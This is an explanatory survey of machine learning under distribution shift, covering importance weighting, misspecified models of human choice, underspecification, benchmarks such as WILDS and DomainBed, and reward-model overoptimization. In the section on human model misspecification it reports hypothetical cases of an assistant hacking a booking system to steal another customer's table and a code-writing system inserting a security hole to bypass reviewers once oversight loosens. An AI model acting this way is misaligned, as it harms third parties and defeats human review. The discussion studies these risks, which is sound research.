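Yamamoto and Wainwright point out that the factor p/(p + λq) stays between 0 and 1 even when the old and new inputs don't overlap. That keeps the method stable, but without overlap p is zero at every new input, so the factor is also zero and the objective gives no weight to f's errors there. The method couldn't correct the line fitted on (0, 1) either.

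Yamamoto and Wainwright tested their method on models they had deliberately made too simple. In one test, a small network with 16 hidden units had to learn from 1,024 labelled examples with 4,096 inputs each, while the mean of the inputs moved by up to three standard deviations in total. Without a shift, plain training, exact weighting and the new method performed alike. As the shift grew, exact weighting deteriorated rapidly, as expected from its average squared weight of 8,100, and the new method remained the most stable. The results are encouraging, but Yamamoto and Wainwright used 128 labelled examples from the new distribution to choose the settings, and they chose from 36 combinations for their method, compared with three for exact weighting. All the shifts were artificial, and they say that tests on natural shifts are still needed.

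Another idea is to compute the weights from a summary of the inputs. If only one of the 100 shifted inputs affects the output, weights based on that input alone have an average squared weight of 1.09 instead of 8,100. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) proves that weighting on a summary can give a strictly smaller expected loss than weighting on the raw inputs, even for a misspecified model. The summary must keep everything that matters for the output, and learning it from the old data adds errors.

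### Why weights change little in very flexible networks

Weights matter because reducing a misspecified model's errors at some inputs can increase its errors at others. This tradeoff disappears when a model fits every training example exactly. If a curve passes through all the points, multiplying the loss at one of them by ten still leaves a total loss of zero.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested this on a network trained to tell photographs of cats from dogs. They weighted one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. Early in training, the weighting strongly affected how many pictures the network classified as dogs, but after 1,000 passes through the data no clear relation remained. On average, 82 percent of 17 differently weighted versions agreed about a test picture. Among copies with the same class weighting and different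 random starting values, 78 percent agreed. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first compares majority votes of nine copies each, which removes some of the randomness. The effect of weighting also faded in a language model they trained to recognise paraphrases.

The reason is clearest for the log loss. Once a classifier gets every training example right, it can lower the loss further by becoming more confident, so its scores keep growing. If an example's score is s in favour of the right answer, its loss is roughly e^(−s), and a weight of 256 has the same effect as lowering s by log 256, or about 5.5. This change is large relative to scores around 5 but very small relative to scores in the hundreds. In simple linear cases, the boundary between the classes then approaches the one farthest from the nearest examples on either side, whatever the weights. *Understanding the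 role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) develops a formal theory of this process.

*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) shows why reweighting the training examples can fail to change the fitted model under squared error. In a linear model with more parameters than training examples, each step of gradient descent changes the parameters by a combination of the training inputs, and the weights affect only how much each input contributes. If the inputs are linearly independent, only one such combination fits all the examples exactly. Training with any fixed positive weights therefore ends at the same parameters as training without weights, if it drives the training error to zero. The result also covers methods that change the weights during training, including most methods of distributionally robust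 optimisation, and it extends to very wide neural networks. A penalty on large parameters helps only if it is strong enough to make the fit to the training data noticeably worse.

Vo (2025), in *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, repeated the cat-and-dog experiment and again saw the effect of the weights fade. Vo also trained models on points from two interlocking crescents. The weights affected the final boundary of a logistic regression, which can't separate the crescents with a straight line, but not that of a small network that separated them completely.

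Most of this evidence concerns weights for whole classes, which correct for label shift. Vo also tried a covariate shift by changing the mix of cats and dogs within a class of animals. Every version of the network had a test accuracy of about 50 percent, no better than guessing, so we can't draw conclusions about weights from the comparison. The results also don't apply to networks whose training stops before they fit their data. Byrd and Lipton found that a penalty on large parameters restores part of the weights' effect, but the strength of the correction then depends on the size of the penalty, which is unrelated to the shift.

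Changing the loss can also keep the weights effective. If the loss falls with the score s like 1/s instead of e^(−s), a weight of 256 has the same effect as dividing the score by 256, however large the scores become. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) reports that weighting with such losses gave statistically significant gains over the usual log loss in all its comparisons.

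### What misspecification means for a flexible network

Ge and colleagues argue that their theory is becoming more relevant because modern models are so large that they come close to containing the truth. Such a model is hardly misspecified under the definition. But their theorem also assumes that the old data determine the parameters, which is false for a network with more parameters than examples.

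Suppose we have exact readings of the parabola at 0, 0.5 and 1, and the model contains all cubic curves. Every curve of the form

y = x² + c × x(x − 0.5)(x − 1)

fits the three readings perfectly. At x = 2 it gives 4 + 3c, which can be any number. The model contains the truth, at c = 0, but nothing in the data favours that value, and weighting the readings makes no difference. The training procedure decides which curve we get.

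A shift harms a straight-line model because the model doesn't contain the right function. A flexible network may contain it, but training may have picked another function that agrees with it only on the old inputs. More varied data can help in both cases, while a larger model helps only in the first. Ge and colleagues also mention a result by Ma and others showing that, for a class of very flexible models, plain fitting is provably worse than the best available method under covariate shift. A model flexible enough to contain the truth therefore comes with a weaker guarantee than a small model that is correct.

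A network can also be wrong because its training data don't contain the quantity people want to know, and making the network more flexible can't fix this.

### Quantities that nobody observes

Economists want to know how much a customer values a drink, but they observe only what the customer buys. They usually assume a model in which the customer's circumstances x influence a hidden value z, which influences the purchase y. They fit the model to predict purchases, then use it to estimate z.

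In *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt argues that this step is unsafe when the model is misspecified. If the model is correct, and some technical conditions hold, the inferred values of z are right in large samples. If the model is wrong, good predictions of y are no evidence that z is right, so a variable labeled "the utility function" may not be the customer's utility function.

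His example is a model of drink purchases that leaves out the weather. Suppose, for illustration, that customers choose a cold drink over a hot one 95 percent of the time on warm days and 20 percent on cool days, and that half the days are warm. Cold drinks then make up 57.5 percent of sales, so a standard choice model without temperature estimates that customers are nearly indifferent between the two. It puts the advantage of a cold drink at 0.3 on the log-odds scale, when the true values are 2.9 on warm days and −1.4 on cool ones. The model predicts average sales perfectly but is wrong about customers' preferences on both warm and cool days.

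The mistake becomes visible when the price changes. Suppose cold drinks become more expensive, which lowers their advantage by 1 on the same scale. The model predicts that their share will fall to 33 percent, but it will fall only to 48 percent, because most customers have a strong preference on any given day and won't switch. Steinhardt mentions other possible errors, such as attributing the preference to something in the data that happens to vary with temperature. He also gives a more consequential example, the design of timber auctions, where officials need to know what bidders value to predict how they will behave under different rules.

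Steinhardt suggests a stricter standard, that we should trust an inferred value only if it leads to good predictions in many different situations, including ones that could occur but haven't. The drinks model would fail this standard if we compared warm and cool days or changed the price. Steinhardt admits that it is unclear how to train a model to meet the standard, since we usually have no data on situations that didn't happen.

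Readers raised several objections. A statistician from Johns Hopkins University doubted that thinking about hypothetical situations avoids misspecification, because a model for predicting them can be misspecified too. This is right, but Steinhardt proposes them mainly as a test for models, and a test can be useful even if it doesn't show how to build a model that passes. Another reader thought that the data were the real problem. Even a correct model can fail when there are too few data, as the cubic curves show. This reader thought that plentiful data that aren't rich enough to reveal the hidden values would mislead only a misspecified model. A third argued that a capable AI system fitting a straight line to data that follow a parabola would try other models until one fitted. That should work for the parabola, but it works less well for hidden variables, because two models can fit all the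 observed behaviour and still give different explanations of it.

### Inferring goals from behaviour

Steinhardt's main interest was in AI systems that learn what people want by watching what they do. Engineers call one version of this *inverse reinforcement learning*. The system observes a person's choices and looks for a *reward function*, a score for each outcome, that would explain them. To do so, it needs an assumption about how people choose. A common one is that they choose an option with probability proportional to

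exp(β × reward),

where a large β describes someone who nearly always picks the best option. This is called *Boltzmann rationality*. The assumed model of human choice is certainly false to some degree, and the reward is never observed.

The system can't avoid the problem by learning people's errors along with their goals, because different combinations of the two can predict the same behaviour. Someone who always takes the apple and leaves the pear may like apples and choose well, or like pears and choose badly. Rohin Shah, who republished Steinhardt's essay in a series on learning human values, considers building in a specific model of human biases instead. He expects such a model to be incomplete and inaccurate, but better than assuming that people choose perfectly.

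Experiments support him on the second point. *Human irrationality* (2021) simulated people with various systematic biases and compared a system given the correct model of each bias with one that always assumed near-perfect Boltzmann rationality. The false assumption hurt the inference of people's goals far more than the biases did, and some biases even made the goals easier to infer. In one example, a simulated person can look only a few steps ahead and walks to a small nearby reward because the large one is too far to see. A system that assumes good planning infers that the nearby reward must be worth almost as much as the distant one.

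A system can also be wrong about which options a person had. Suppose a commuter prefers the train to the bus and the bus to walking. During a rail strike, the commuter takes the bus. A system with no information about the strike would infer that the commuter prefers the bus to the train. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) finds that, in the most extreme case, such an error moves the system's estimate strongly towards the opposite of the true reward. But some wrong assumptions about the options do much less harm than others, so designers who are unsure may be able to choose an assumption that would do less harm if it were wrong.

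*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong and Bhatia, 2022) shows that even when the model of human choice is nearly right, it is possible to construct small biases in behaviour that cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. But under assumptions that Hong and Bhatia consider reasonable, the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model. They checked these conclusions in control tasks with simulated and human data.

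A choice between two options shows how both answers can be true. Under Boltzmann rationality with β = 1, the difference in reward between the options is the logarithm of the odds of choosing one over the other. Suppose a driver dislikes a dangerous shortcut so much that they would deliberately take it only once in a million trips. The difference in reward is then 13.8. If absent-mindedness, which the model ignores, makes the driver take it once in a thousand trips, the inferred difference is only 6.9. A change of a tenth of a percentage point in behaviour has halved the inferred dislike, and the error would be larger if the deliberate choice were rarer. Near even odds, the same change in behaviour would shift the inferred difference by only 0.004. If every option has a probability of at least 10 percent, the error in the reward is never more than about 11 times the error in the probability.

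The encouraging result means that better models of human choice can lead to better inferred goals, which the first result alone would leave in doubt. But the example also suggests being careful about outcomes that people consider terrible. People rarely choose these outcomes, so their behaviour contains little information about exactly how terrible they are, yet these are the outcomes a system most needs to avoid.

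The same difficulty arises when people rate a system's work instead of demonstrating what they want. In the talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Dragan (2024) gives the example of someone who asks an assistant for a table at a full restaurant. The assistant hacks the booking system and replaces another customer's name with the user's. The user sees only the reservation and gives a good rating. A system that treats ratings as a direct measure of what people want will learn that this was good work.

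One reply is that a capable system would know that people don't want this. Dragan largely agrees. She used to worry that a robot told to clean a room would knock down a house of cards, and she now thinks that a language model would know better. But the training doesn't reward that knowledge. One approach she finds promising is to ask the model what people want and use its answers as the goal. In her 2024 example, however, a model that was asked to explain its answer rejected a proposal to make people falsely believe they were happy. When asked only for a yes or no, it accepted the proposal.

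She is mainly concerned about what happens when the situation changes. Suppose people reward a system for writing code that passes review and goes into use. As long as reviewers check every change, a system that aims to write code people want will mostly act the same way as one that aims to get code into use, so people can't tell from the ratings which goal it has learned. Later, people give the system more permissions and check its work less. If it has learned the second goal, it may then have reason to add a security hole that lets it bypass the reviewers altogether.

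## Tests of machine-learning systems after a change of distribution

Dragan's problem, that we can't tell from ratings which of two goals a system has learned, also occurs in much simpler systems. Many prediction functions can perform equally well on data from the same distribution, so we can't tell which one training has produced by testing on more of that data.

### Equal scores, different networks

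In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure *underspecified* if it could return many functions that do equally well on ordinary tests. To see how much this matters, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in their random seed, a number that determines the network's starting values, among other things.

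On ordinary test photographs, the copies had an average accuracy of 75.9 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, the average was 19.7 percent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The test has 50,000 photographs, so sampling error alone would produce a standard deviation of only about 0.2 points. A copy's accuracy on pixelated photographs was almost unrelated to its accuracy on ordinary photographs or on photographs damaged in other ways. Someone who picks the copy that is most accurate on pixelated photographs therefore can't expect it to do well on photographs with motion blur.

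The copies also made different mistakes. Two of them typically disagreed on about 16 percent of the ordinary photographs, but on about 51 percent of the pictures in ObjectNet, which show everyday objects in unusual positions and settings.

If the training data were misleading, all the copies should fail in the same way. D'Amour and colleagues mention a network that relied on surgical ink marks to recognise skin cancer, because doctors had marked the spots they thought were cancerous. The marks helped identify cancer in the training data, so any copy that learned those data well would use them. The 50 image classifiers had no such shared reason to fail.

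Underspecification can occur even when the model is exactly true. In an epidemic model, suppose that each infected person infects β others per day while nearly everyone is still susceptible, and that people stay infectious for D days on average. Early case numbers then grow at the rate β − 1/D, so fitting them determines only this difference. Cases grow by about 10 percent a day whether β = 0.3 and D = 5 or β = 0.15 and D = 20. But at the peak, 6 percent of people are infected at once with the five-day illness and 30 percent with the twenty-day illness. Better knowledge of how long patients stay infectious would distinguish the two cases, which fit the early numbers equally well.

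D'Amour and colleagues found similar variation elsewhere. They trained the language model BERT five times from scratch and adapted each copy 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. All 100 versions agreed well with human judgements, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90. Yet the correlation between a version's gender associations for professions and the real share of women in those professions ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. The performance of ten networks that detect eye disease also varied more on images from a type of camera missing from their training data than on the ordinary test.

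### Ten real shifts

The changes that systems meet in use are messier and harder to study than artificial damage such as pixelation. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembled ten data sets with real shifts, such as those between hospitals, regions or users. It compared ordinary training, which minimises the average loss, with three methods designed for shifts. CORAL makes a network's internal features similar across the training groups, IRM looks for relations that hold in all of them, and Group DRO concentrates on the group with the largest loss.

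| Task | What changes | Score without the shift | Score after the shift | Best of the three methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours in tissue slides | Hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 | 68.4 |
| Animals in camera-trap photos | Cameras | 47.0 | 31.0 | 32.8 |
| Land use in satellite images, worst region | Later years | 48.6 | 32.3 | 31.7 |
| Sentiment of reviews, user at the 10th percentile | Users | 71.9 | 53.8 | 53.3 |
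| Code completion | Software projects | 75.4 | 67.9 | 65.9 |
| Toxic comments, worst group | Share of each group | 92.2 | 56.0 | 70.0 |

The scores are accuracies in percent, except for the animals, where the score is an average over species that counts rare and common ones equally. For the tissue slides, the result varied by about six or seven points between repetitions, so the difference between 70.3 and 68.4 means little. The toxic comments were the only data on which any of the three methods clearly beat ordinary training.

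For the WILDS benchmark, Koh and colleagues chose data sets in which a shift in distribution caused a large drop in performance, so WILDS doesn't show how often shifts do harm. They left out several other data sets, including some with shifts over time in product and restaurant reviews, because accuracy fell only a little.

Koh and colleagues also checked whether a drop in accuracy came from the shift or from the difficulty of the new cases. A system trained to find wheat heads in European fields does worse in North America, possibly in part because densely packed wheat is harder for any system. Training on a mixture that included North American fields raised accuracy there from 49.6 to 63.3 percent, so much of the loss was avoidable. A model that predicted whether a pedestrian stopped by the New York police had a weapon did much worse for some racial groups and places. Training on those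 groups or places alone did not help, so the shift was not the cause. Koh and colleagues suspect that the data were noisier for those groups and places, perhaps because of biased policing.

Unlike D'Amour and colleagues, they found that scores generally varied only slightly more between repetitions after a shift than before it, possibly because they chose settings on a separate validation set that had undergone a similar shift.

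### Why ordinary training was hard to beat

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, suspected that papers on new methods had compared them with poorly tuned ordinary training. They built DomainBed to test nine methods on the same seven image collections. Each collection has several *domains*, such as photographs, paintings and cartoons, and the test withholds one domain during training. To tune every method equally, they tried 20 random combinations of settings for each. They repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

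Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that ordinary training averaged 67.0 percent accuracy on domains withheld from training, while CORAL, the best method designed for changes of distribution, averaged 67.2 percent. No method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average, however the settings were chosen. Ordinary training also beat the best published results on the four datasets where they compared them directly. They attribute this to a larger network, varied distortions of the training images and careful tuning.

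Colored MNIST, one of the seven collections, shows why tuning matters so much. Researchers coloured handwritten digits so that colour predicts the label in the training domains, but the strength or direction of that relation changes in the hidden domain. In the original version, colour gives the right answer for 90 percent of the digits in one training domain and 80 percent in another, but only 10 percent in the hidden domain. The shape of the digit gives the right answer 75 percent of the time in all three. A network that maximises accuracy on the training domains will therefore use colour.

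Invariant risk minimization (IRM) should ignore colour because its relation to the label isn't stable. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose the settings using held-out data from the training domains, IRM scored 51.8 percent and ordinary training 52.0. When they used data from the hidden domain instead, the scores were 70.2 and 58.5 percent. IRM could find the stable relation, but someone without data from the hidden domain would not have known which settings to use. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore regard a method as incomplete unless it includes a rule for choosing its settings.

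A validation set from a domain used for neither training nor testing can help in choosing a model, but the evidence is mixed. It worked at least as well as validation data from the training domains in WILDS, but worse in DomainBed. Koh and colleagues suggest that this is because WILDS has many similar domains, such as hundreds of cameras, while DomainBed has a few very different ones. A network's score on cartoons, for example, is a poor guide to its score on photographs.

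The penalty that many special methods add to the training loss may also explain the disappointing results. *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) argues that the penalty increases ordinary error, which harms performance everywhere. It proposes reducing the penalty as far as possible while keeping the ordinary loss at its minimum.

Newer comparisons have extended DomainBed's format. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) compares nine methods for systems that combine several kinds of input, using the same network designs, data splits and tuning rules for each. It also tests the methods when one kind of input is corrupted or missing.

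### Accuracy before and after the shift

If special methods add so little, improving a model's accuracy on the old data may be enough. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Accuracy on the Line* with more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour rules to large networks. They applied Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution function, to each model's accuracy before and after a shift, then plotted the second value against the first. On many data sets the points lay almost exactly on a straight line. The line explained 99.7 percent of the variation for a new version of a standard set of small photographs and 98.4 percent for the satellite images in WILDS.

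The line usually lies below the line of equal accuracy. Suppose a shift lowers every model's transformed accuracy by 0.5. A model with 80 percent accuracy then drops to 63 percent, while a model with 95 percent drops to 87. The better model stays ahead and loses fewer percentage points. Larger training sets, longer training and different settings moved models along the line but rarely off it.

The relation between accuracy on the old and new data had clear exceptions. On the tissue slides, models with 95 percent accuracy at the old hospitals scored between 50 and 95 percent at the new one. Strongly distorting the training pictures reduced this spread but did not remove it. The relation was also weak when Miller and colleagues added random noise to small photographs.

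Models that are more accurate before a shift are usually more accurate after it, but this relation can reverse. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) reports that when many training labels were wrong, models that were more accurate before the shift were less accurate after it. This happened with coloured digits and satellite images. With the satellite images, the usual relation returned when training stopped before the networks had fitted every wrong label.

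Salaudeen (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, questions what it means when models that are more accurate on the original data are also more accurate on the new data. The paper argues that many popular tests don't contain the kind of shift they are supposed to measure. If a network recognises cows partly by the grass, and the new pictures also show cows on grass, the shortcut still helps, so ordinary training scores best.

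A model can have high average accuracy and still do badly on unusual cases. Suppose 900 of 1,000 new pictures show animals in their usual surroundings and 100 show cows on sand. A simple model gets 75 percent of the usual pictures right and 50 percent of the unusual ones, or 72.5 percent overall. A second model, which was more accurate on the old data, gets 87 percent and 20 percent right, or 80.3 percent overall. The second model seems safer if judged by overall accuracy, although it fails on four out of five cows on sand.

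Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, found subsets of this kind in widely used tests. According to MIT IMES's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, they trained thousands of models and looked for new examples that the most accurate models got wrong, setting aside pictures that were simply hard to classify. Such a search could produce a reversed relation from noise alone, so it matters that the examples they found are also related in meaning.

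*Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Prediction Shortcuts?* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) compared language models' results on unfamiliar question-answering data with their reliance on known shortcuts. Some of the unfamiliar data sets revealed this reliance less well than an ordinary test did, partly because the same shortcuts also worked on them. A high score on a new data set is therefore reassuring only if the shortcuts that people worry about would fail on it.

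### Did the inputs change, or the relation?

Most of these tests use images, where a picture of a cow still shows a cow whatever the background. In tables about people, the relation between inputs and outcome often changes along with the inputs. *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a test called WhyShift and examined natural shifts in five tabular data sets with 86,000 combinations of models and settings. It found that changes in this relation were the most common kind of shift.

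To separate the two causes, one can calculate how accurate the old model would have been if only the mix of inputs had changed. Suppose a model is correct for 90 percent of young people and 70 percent of old people, and the two groups are equally common, so its overall accuracy is 80 percent. In a new city, 80 percent of people are old. If nothing else had changed, the model's accuracy there would be 74 percent. If its actual accuracy is 65 percent, the new mix accounts for 6 points of the loss, and the remaining 9 must come from changes within the groups.

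This calculation requires outcomes from the new city, and it counts any unrecorded difference between the people as a change in the relation. It is still useful, because importance weighting could recover some of the 6 points but not the 9.

### Training on the worst-performing group

Group DRO applies the worst-case formula to groups that people have named beforehand. It works as follows.

1. Label every training example with its group.
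2. At each step, compute the average loss in each group.
3. Multiply each group's weight by e^(η × loss), where η is a small positive number, and rescale the weights to add up to 1.
4. Adjust the network to reduce the weighted loss, then return to step 2.

A group that the network performs badly on gains weight until the network improves on it. Like other weighting methods, this has little effect on a network flexible enough to fit every example exactly, so engineers combine the weighting with a strong regularization penalty or stop training early.

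On the toxic comments in WILDS, Group DRO raised accuracy in the worst demographic group from 56.0 to 70.0 percent. CORAL and IRM raised it to 65.6 and 66.3 percent, but Koh and colleagues explain that these gains arose because their versions of the two methods trained the network on more comments from the minority. Changing the proportions of the groups may therefore account on its own for about 10 of the 14 points that Group DRO gained. All three results are still far below the average accuracy of 92.2 percent over all comments.

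Often nobody has labelled the groups. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, tries to find the neglected examples automatically in Waterbirds, a set of pictures in which most waterbirds appear in front of water and most landbirds in front of land. A network learns one common rule for the typical pictures but fits each exception separately, so its answers for the exceptions are more fragile. Kumar fully trains a network, changes every training picture in the same small way, and marks the pictures whose answers flip. Rebalancing the training data with these marks raised accuracy in the worst group from 57.3 to 80.8 percent, about four-fifths of the gain from using true group labels, which raised it to 85.8 percent. However, researchers built Waterbirds to contain one strong shortcut.

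A method's success on one such data set may be a poor guide to its success on another. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) compared the worst-group performance of the same methods on different tests. The results on Waterbirds and on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, agreed only slightly. Methods that did well on Waterbirds tended to do badly on NICO++, a larger set of pictures with varied backgrounds.

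Validation scores can also mislead when a group is very small. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that validation scores for corrected networks were too optimistic and sometimes led to the wrong choice of settings. Suppose a validation set has only two examples of a rare group. A network that guesses, with an even chance of being right on each, gets both right a quarter of the time. If an engineer tries 20 such networks, at least one will almost certainly have a perfect score on that group.

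### Learning relations that stay stable

Group DRO protects against changes in the proportions of known groups. Other methods try to learn which relations would still hold after a change that goes beyond anything in the data.

*Anchor regression* uses a recorded variable, the anchor, that affects the other variables but isn't affected by them. Suppose we predict fitness Y from exercise X. Exercise depends on the weather A, which is the anchor, and on general health H, which nobody records, so X = A + H. Fitness is Y = X + H. A and H are independent, each with variance 1. Each unit of exercise adds one unit of fitness, but healthier people both exercise more and are fitter for the same amount of exercise, so ordinary least squares gives a slope of 1.5.

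For a slope b, the prediction error is (1 − b)A + (2 − b)H. Anchor regression splits the error into the part that a linear function of the anchor can predict and the rest, and multiplies the squared anchor part by γ. Here it minimises

(2 − b)² + γ(1 − b)²,

which gives b = (2 + γ)/(1 + γ). At γ = 1 this is least squares, and as γ grows the slope approaches the causal effect, 1. The next table shows the mean squared error if the weather later varies more than it did in the training data.

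| Method | Slope | Same weather | Swings 3 times as large | Swings 10 times as large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 1.5 | 0.50 | 2.50 | 25.25 |
| Anchor regression, γ = 9 | 1.1 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 1.81 |
| Causal effect | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With γ = 9, the method minimizes the error for swings three times as large, because variance grows with the square of the swings. The causal slope is safest against enormous swings, but its error is twice that of least squares when nothing changes. None of these slopes protects against a change that acts in another way, such as a new drug that alters how exercise affects fitness.

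Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments*, study the case where data come from only one setting and there is no anchor. They assume that the outcome is a causal function g₀ of the inputs plus noise that is independent of the value of g₀. Under this assumption, the average squared error of g₀ must be the same whether its prediction is high or low. They use this property to judge any candidate function g.

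1. Compute g's prediction and squared error for every observation.
2. For each threshold s, keep only the observations with predictions up to s. This is a *synthetic environment*, with a different mix of inputs but the same relation to the outcome.
3. Compare the average squared error in that environment with the overall average, and multiply the difference by the share of observations in the environment.
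4. Square the results, average them over all thresholds, and add λ times this average to g's ordinary loss.

For example, if the average squared error is 1 for the lower half of the predictions and 3 for the upper half, the penalty before multiplying by λ is 1/12. If the error is the same everywhere, the penalty is zero. Larger values of λ favour functions whose errors don't depend on the prediction, which protects against changes in how common high and low predictions are.

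A function can have a constant squared error without being causal. In the fitness example, when weather and health are normally distributed, least squares already has a constant squared error, so the method would keep the slope of 1.5 for every λ. The key assumption fails there because health affects both exercise and fitness. Yang and colleagues say that data from a single setting can't test the causal interpretation, and they need a further condition to single out g₀.

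When several real environments are available, the penalty can be combined with *DRIG*, a method that penalises a model when its loss is larger in other environments than in a reference one. In a test on measurements of single cells after interventions on genes, the combination had the lowest worst-case error in most settings. This test is more relevant than a simulation, but experiments on genes supply unusually clear environments, which a hospital or a bank rarely has.

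### Broad pretraining

Some of the largest gains have come from training first on a very large and varied collection of data, and then on the task. D'Amour and colleagues also tested BiT, a larger network that Google had first trained on 300 million pictures.

| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9% | 86.2% |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 55.5% |
| Low contrast | 9.1% | 46.2% |
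| Motion blur | 10.0% | 51.5% |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 52.0% |

BiT differs in both size and training data, so the table can't show which helped. BiT was also still underspecified. Among 30 copies that differed only in the last stage of training, the standard deviation was 0.1 points on ordinary photographs and 1.9 points on low-contrast pictures.

In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the web. Without training on ImageNet's labels, CLIP matched the 76.2 percent accuracy on ImageNet of an ordinary network trained on them. It scored 72.3 percent on ObjectNet, compared with the ordinary network's 32.6, and 60.2 percent on sketches, compared with 25.2. Fang and colleagues concluded in 2022 that the main reason for CLIP's robustness was the diversity of its training pictures rather than the captions. When OpenAI fitted a classifier on CLIP's features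 to ImageNet, accuracy on ImageNet rose by about nine percentage points, but average accuracy under the shifts fell slightly.

For a network trained on thousands of sketches, another sketch isn't from a new distribution. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) points out that DomainBed's rules don't address what data a pretrained network was trained on. This hardly matters to a user, who is happy if the shift has disappeared. But it means that broad pretraining helps most with changes that somebody has already photographed or written about. In Miller and colleagues' tests, pretraining on ImageNet changed the linear relation between accuracy before and after the shift for camera-trap photos, but not for satellite images.

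### Large models in 2025 and 2026

In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, Salaudeen disputes some people's current assumption that ordinary training on enough data will handle distribution shift. Several recent tests support him.

*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) collected questions about pictures that a strong model, GPT-4o, had answered wrongly because of a misleading association. The best of 15 large models answered 37.1 percent of them correctly. Further training on artificial examples of such associations raised accuracy to 78.4 percent, and the improvement extended to kinds of association not included in that training. Because the questions were selected from one model's mistakes, the 37.1 percent figure can't be used to estimate how often such errors occur in normal use, but it does show that the errors are systematic enough for other models to share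 them. All the questions were multiple-choice, so the test doesn't cover errors in free descriptions.

Misleading associations in training data can also cause language models to make errors that detectors miss. If people with a certain surname nearly always have the same nationality in the training texts, a model may give that nationality with high confidence for someone who is an exception. Many detectors check for low confidence, or for answers that change when the question is repeated, so they would miss this error. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) varied the strength of such associations and found that they undermine detectors based on confidence, consistency and the model's internal state.

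Reward models face a shift that their own use creates. A *reward model* learns from human comparisons to score a language model's answers, and developers then train the language model to get high scores. As that training proceeds, the answers become less like those that people compared. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They let a large reward model play the part of the human judges and trained smaller ones on its verdicts. When they picked the best of n answers according to a small model, the true score followed roughly

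d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the new answers and the original ones, and α and β are positive constants. The true score therefore rises until d = α/(2β) and then falls, while the small model's own score keeps rising. Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the damage but did not remove it.

Even small changes to a text can lower a model's accuracy. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) rewrote the inputs of leading reward models without changing which answer was better. Accuracy fell substantially, in some cases below random guessing. Training a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores roughly halved the drop on one group of difficult examples and also helped against other kinds of rewriting.

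Training at larger scale on broader data has greatly reduced errors on images with unfamiliar styles, poor quality or unusual settings. It has done less to reduce errors caused by associations that hold in most of the training data, because more data of the same kind contain the same associations.

### A little data from the new setting

WILDS gives a rough idea of how much new data can help. When Koh and colleagues replaced part of the training data with labelled examples from the new setting, accuracy on satellite images from the worst region rose from 32.3 to 48.6 percent. Accuracy on microscope images of cells rose from 29.9 to 39.8 percent. None of the methods designed to handle a change of distribution came close to either gain, but these experiments used many new labels.

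With few labels, it is safer to adjust only a small part of the model. Suppose a railway station opens and house prices rise by $50,000, while the old model's errors on individual sales have a standard deviation of $100,000. We can add the average error on k new sales to every prediction. The uncorrected model has a squared bias of 50,000², and the correction has a variance of 100,000²/k, so the correction helps on average when k is more than four. Estimating a separate correction for every size and type of house would take many more sales.

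Engineers do something similar with networks, keeping the learned features and retraining only the last layer on a small set in which all groups are equally common. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson showed in 2022 that this can match much more complicated methods on tests with a strong shortcut. However, the 2026 reproducibility study found that both this method and Group DRO performed worse when a group had too few examples.

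Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note of their own test that, in practice, anyone who wanted to classify cartoons would collect a small set of labelled cartoons.

### What people need to know in advance

The remedies differ mainly in how much someone has to know about the change before it happens.

| Remedy | What people need to know or have | What it can't handle |
|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | The groups, with examples of each | A new group, or a new relation within a group |
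| Automatic group detection | That the exceptions occur in the training data | Shortcuts without exceptions in the data |
| Anchor regression and DRIG | A recorded source of change, and roughly how strong it may become | Changes from other sources |
| Synthetic environments | That the noise is independent of the causal prediction | Changes in the relation itself |
| Broad pretraining | Nothing specific, if the data are varied enough | Associations that the whole collection shares |
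| New labelled data | Nothing, but people must wait for the change | Harm done before the labels arrive |

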